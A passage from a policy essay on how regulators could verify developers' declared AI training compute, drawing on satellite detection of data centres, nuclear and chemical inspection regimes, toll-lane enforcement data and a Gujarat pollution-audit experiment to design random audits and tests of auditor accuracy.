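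The argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and that all of them take part. The reporting limit also has to be well below the threshold. If cloud companies reported only jobs above 10^25 FLOP, none of the three jobs in the example would appear. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the company would have to split its run into at least 25 pieces to keep them all out of the reports.

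If a developer owns its data centres, the regulator has to add up the unexplained compute from all of them, because three data centres with 4 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained at each could together have hosted a run above the EU threshold. Splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the chip-hours it needs, so a complete chip registry would still show who had enough chips for it.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

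Chips that never entered a registry must still be housed somewhere, and a large AI data centre is easy to distinguish from an ordinary building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that identify one in satellite images.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these, but it becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into some 2,000 square metres. It usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A program they cite for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

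The table compares what an observer might notice with how long each site would need to reach the thresholds at 40% utilisation.

| H100s on site | Appearance from above | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9.5 months | 8 years |
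| 100 | Fits into a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellite images work reasonably well for the American threshold, because a site small enough to escape notice would usually take years to reach it. But they work poorly for the EU threshold, because a site with 1,000 chips could be mistaken for the back of a supermarket and still reach that threshold in under ten months.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might conceal one with 10,000 chips, possibly even 100,000. They point out that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records could narrow the search, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power day and night.

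Satellite images may be more useful for checking sites the regulator already knows about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's site in Memphis with the companies' announcements, and found inconsistencies in both cases. A regulator could similarly compare images with a declared chip count, since a site with cooling for 50 megawatts is unlikely to contain only 10,000 H100s.

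For small or well-hidden sites, the regulator depends mostly on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking financial records of chip rentals and hiring, interviewing researchers, and providing secure channels for whistleblowers. It also argues that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and has no other notable physical footprint. But hiding a data centre can create new witnesses. In an example from Baker and colleagues, an owner who puts one underwater has to hire one of the few companies that know how to do it.

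### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that an accurate declaration can still be incomplete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that none of it has gone missing. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and reported nothing amiss. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were visiting. They uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War.

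The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

A regulator that audits only declared training runs repeats the IAEA's mistake in Iraq, where it checked only declared uranium. The regulator should also require owners to declare their chips and data centres, including those they say they don't use for training, and it should be able to enter the other buildings on a site.

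Past use of compute is harder to account for than missing uranium, which still exists and may be found years later. A chip-hour is gone once it has passed, whether the chip was training a model or sitting idle, and training leaves no particles for inspectors to swab from a wall. The regulator therefore has to collect meter readings and job records at the time. The chips themselves are easier to track, because they come from a few factories and can carry serial numbers.

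The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of undeclared sites. Inspectors routinely visit the chemical plants that countries have declared. A member that suspects another of hiding something can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no country has ever used this power.

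The threat of a challenge inspection may have been enough to deter cheating. It is at least as likely that governments are reluctant to accuse one another in public, since they might be wrong, reveal an intelligence source or invite a challenge in return. The record fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that a similar power would be enough on its own for an AI regulator.

A regulator could avoid the problem by making such visits routine. Suppose a country has 100 buildings that draw more than 10 megawatts around the clock and are not on the list of AI data centres. If inspectors visit a random 20 of them each year, a hidden data centre among them has a 20% chance of a visit in a given year and a 49% chance over three years. A paper mill that gets a visit has no reason to feel accused. Inspectors could still go straight to a building when they have a tip.

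A national regulator also has an advantage over both treaty bodies, because a court can order a company to admit inspectors, and the law can treat a refusal as a violation in itself. But to inspect a data centre in another country, the regulator would need that country's government to consent, just as the IAEA does.

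## Measuring how much under-reporting remains

A regulator can audit logs, collect power readings and inspect data centres and still not know how many false declarations it misses. The number it catches is a poor guide because it depends on where the regulator looks. To find out how many it misses, the regulator has to check a random sample of declarations by a method that doesn't rely on what the developer declared.

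### 971 patrol contacts in San Mateo County

People can easily mistake enforcement figures for a measure of how much under-reporting remains. In 2026 the managers of the Highway 101 toll lanes in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, reported that the Highway Patrol had made 971 enforcement contacts with drivers, about 72% of which involved an occupancy citation. The San Mateo Daily Journal took the data as confirmation that the problem was not resolving on its own.

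That may be true, but the 72% is not a violation rate, because officers choose whom to stop. They pull over cars that look short of passengers, so they rarely stop an honest carpool. Suppose 10,000 declared carpools pass a patrol that has time for 139 stops. It stops 100 cars that are visibly short of passengers and 39 for speeding and other offences. Occupancy citations then make up 72% of the stops, whether 500 or 5,000 of the declarations were false.

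The citation share also depends on police priorities. On Interstate 680, across the bay, occupancy citations rose from 17% of contacts in late 2022 to 37% the next spring, then fell to 29% by the end of 2023, according to BAIFA (2024), the public authority that runs those lanes. A change in what officers were looking for is a likelier explanation than a change in drivers' honesty.

Even the number of contacts is hard to interpret. On Interstate 880, some officers began waiting in the median, where drivers could see them, to deter false tag settings. Contacts fell from about 3,200 in one quarter to 1,768 in the next. Deterrence might explain the drop, but the Highway Patrol was also short of staff and filled only 73% of the hours BAIFA had requested.

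San Mateo's officials acknowledge that they don't know the violation rate. In *Cheating brazen in new toll lanes*, Cartwright quotes the programme director, Kim Comstock: "Is everybody telling the truth? We're not sure." San Mateo County Transportation Authority's *Report of the TA Citizens Advisory Committee* (2026) puts occupancy citations at roughly 200 in February, out of hundreds of thousands of trips. Cartwright reports that 46% of trips in an earlier year claimed three or more occupants. If the same share applied to 500,000 trips in February, 200 citations would prove that about 0.09% of the claims were false, but the true share could be 1% or 40%.

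### Drawing the sample

The county could measure the rate by picking times and places at random, counting the people in every car that passed, and comparing each count with the tag's setting. Los Angeles did something close to this from overpasses, and SBCTA planned its camera trial to link occupant counts to toll transactions without fining anyone.

An AI regulator needs both targeted and random audits. Auditors should look at the largest jobs, the oddest segments and the companies that whistleblowers name to catch cheats. But to measure the violation rate, they have to choose declarations at random and audit them in full, including those nobody suspects.

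One programme can do both if it records how it chose each case. Suppose the regulator has 100 declarations and audits ten suspicious ones, plus ten drawn at random from the other 90. It finds five false declarations among the suspicious ones and one among the random ones. Each random audit represents nine declarations, so the estimate is 5 + 9 = 14 false declarations out of 100. The raw audit result, six out of 20 or 30%, is too high because the regulator audited every suspicious declaration but only one in nine of the others. The estimate of 14 is still rough, because nine of the 14 depend on a single finding.

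The regulator also needs a suitable list to sample from. In the EU, a sample of notifications would leave out every developer that puts its model's training compute below 10^25 FLOP, and some of those may under-report the most. The regulator should therefore also sample from the technical files of smaller models and from the known owners and renters of large clusters.

### Thirty audits that find nothing

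Suppose auditors draw 30 runs at random from a large number and find no false declarations. If a share p of all declarations is false, and an audit always recognises a false one, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^30. That chance is 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If a sample of 30 declarations contains no false ones, the true rate of false declarations could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would include at least one false declaration more than 95% of the time.

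If an audit detects a false declaration only with probability d, the chance that n audits find none is (1 − d × p)^n, where p is the share of declarations that are false. If d is one half, the upper bound on p after 30 audits that find none is about 19%, double the bound with perfect detection. The bound is approximately 3 / (n × d).

| Random audits, none finding a false declaration | Bound if audits detect every false declaration | If they detect half | If they detect a quarter |
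|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 38% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

A tax authority can make up for mediocre audits by doing more of them, but an AI regulator has so few declarations to check that it will soon have audited them all. After that, it can lower the upper bound on remaining under-reporting only by making its audits better at detecting it.

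Suppose there are only 30 runs and the regulator audits them all. If its auditors recognise every false declaration, they know the violation rate exactly. If they have a 50% chance of recognising each one and find none, there could still be four, because the chance of missing all four is 0.5^4, or 6.3%. Five would be unlikely, because the chance of missing them all is 3.1%. So up to 13% of the declarations could be false even though the regulator audited every run. If the auditors recognise only one false declaration in ten, they have a 5.2% chance of missing all of them if there are 28, so finding none in 30 runs is very weak evidence of compliance.

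A regulator with 30 declarations to check and a fixed budget might have to choose between shallow audits of all 30, which would detect half of the false ones, and thorough audits of 15, which would detect every false one among those 15. The two plans deter equally well, because each has a 50% chance of catching any given false declaration. If the audits find nothing, at most three of the 30 declarations could be false under the thorough plan, compared with four under the shallow one. Thorough audits also give the regulator better evidence if it has to go to court.

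If auditors also wrongly condemn honest declarations, with probability e, the violation rate is roughly:

p = (share flagged as false − e) / (d − e)

Suppose auditors flag three of 30 randomly chosen runs. If they flag 50% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, the estimated violation rate is 11%. If they wrongly flag 10% of honest runs, the estimate is zero, because 30 honest runs would produce three flags on average. The regulator therefore has to know both error rates, and ordinary audits don't reveal them.

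### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

Detection also depends on whether auditors have a reason to report what they find. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions. The factories hired and paid the auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to it, and the rest kept the old system.

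Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended instead on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

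The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

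Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. The pollution they reported was 0.10 standard deviations higher than under the old system, or 0.21 higher relative to the back-checks. The change can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the scheme, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them.

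Some six months after the last audits, actual pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

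Reported pollution therefore rose while real pollution fell, and a regulator who read only the auditors' reports might have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse. An AI regulator that improves its audits should expect to find more false declarations at first, even if developers are becoming more honest.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that the colleges might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

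### Who selects and pays compute auditors

AI companies have much the same power over their assessors as Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most assessment organisations. Even an assessor that takes no money from a company may soften its findings for fear of losing access to the next model. The paper lists other ways to fund assessors, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by the regulator, but recommends none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat results are a good reason to try the regulator-run pool first.

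For compute audits, developers could pay a levy into the pool. The regulator would set a fee that covers a full audit and choose the auditor at random from an approved list. Learning a developer's systems takes time, so an assignment should probably last two or three years. Duflo and colleagues give the same reason for suggesting longer assignments for financial auditors.

The list of approved auditors might be short. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI, and presumably few of them can read a training log. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. If only three firms qualify, a developer can build close relationships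 with all three, and random assignment loses much of its value.

A regulator that uses its own staff avoids the payment problem, but its staff may hope for a job at a developer. Requiring a waiting period before they take one would help.

Gujarat's 20% back-check rate would be too low for compute audits. With 15 audits a year, the regulator would repeat three, and if all three repeats confirmed the original results, up to eight of the 15 could still be wrong. The regulator should repeat nearly all the audits, at least in part.

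### Testing the auditors

The regulator can measure the detection probability by planting false records. Auditors would spot an invented company in an industry this small, so a real developer would have to lend the log of a finished run. A separate team would falsify the log, for example by deleting a month of training, leaving out discarded synthetic data or hiding extra steps in one segment. Before the audit, the team would lodge a hash of the true record with a third party. The auditors would treat the file as ordinary work, and the regulator would promise not to penalise the developer for the planted errors.

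If the auditors catch 16 of 20 planted records, the estimated detection probability is 80%, but with so few tests it could be from 56% to 94%. At 80%, 30 random audits that found nothing would put an upper limit of 12% on the violation rate. A cautious regulator would assume 56%, which raises the limit to 17%. The planted records also have to be good forgeries, since auditors who catch clumsy ones may miss what a company's best engineers could devise. Including some honest but untidy files would show how often the auditors make false accusations.

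A second team can audit the same files without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 12 omissions and the second finds ten, six of which are the same. The second team found half of the omissions that the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all omissions, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same well-hidden omissions, so the second team should use different evidence where it can, such as cloud bills or power readings.

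The regulator should publish the error rates, the number of random audits and the audit findings every year, but it can keep secret which forgeries worked. An outside body might run the tests more honestly than the regulator would. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

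### Figures that would show failure

The regulator should set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever they show. The limits below are suggestions, and a legislature might reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Figure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Upper bound on the share of false declarations | Above 10% |
| Planted false records | Auditors miss more than half |
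| Honest files in the same test | Auditors flag more than one in 20 |
| Repeat audits | The second team overturns more than one result in ten |
| Violation rate in random audits, year by year | No fall after several years of enforcement |
| Compute hidden in the false declarations found | Enough to put even one model above the threshold |

With 30 runs, all audited and none found false, the regulator would need a detection probability of at least 53% to meet the first limit. If it has never planted a false record, it can't say whether it meets that limit, however many clean audits it reports.

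A cluster of declarations just below 10^25 FLOP would be another warning sign, like the cluster of readings just under the limit in Gujarat. But honest developers may also plan their runs to stay below the threshold. In Gujarat, the colleges' back-checks ruled out the innocent explanation because their readings did not cluster just under the limit. An AI regulator could make the same comparison with outside estimates of compute, if those estimates are accurate enough to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
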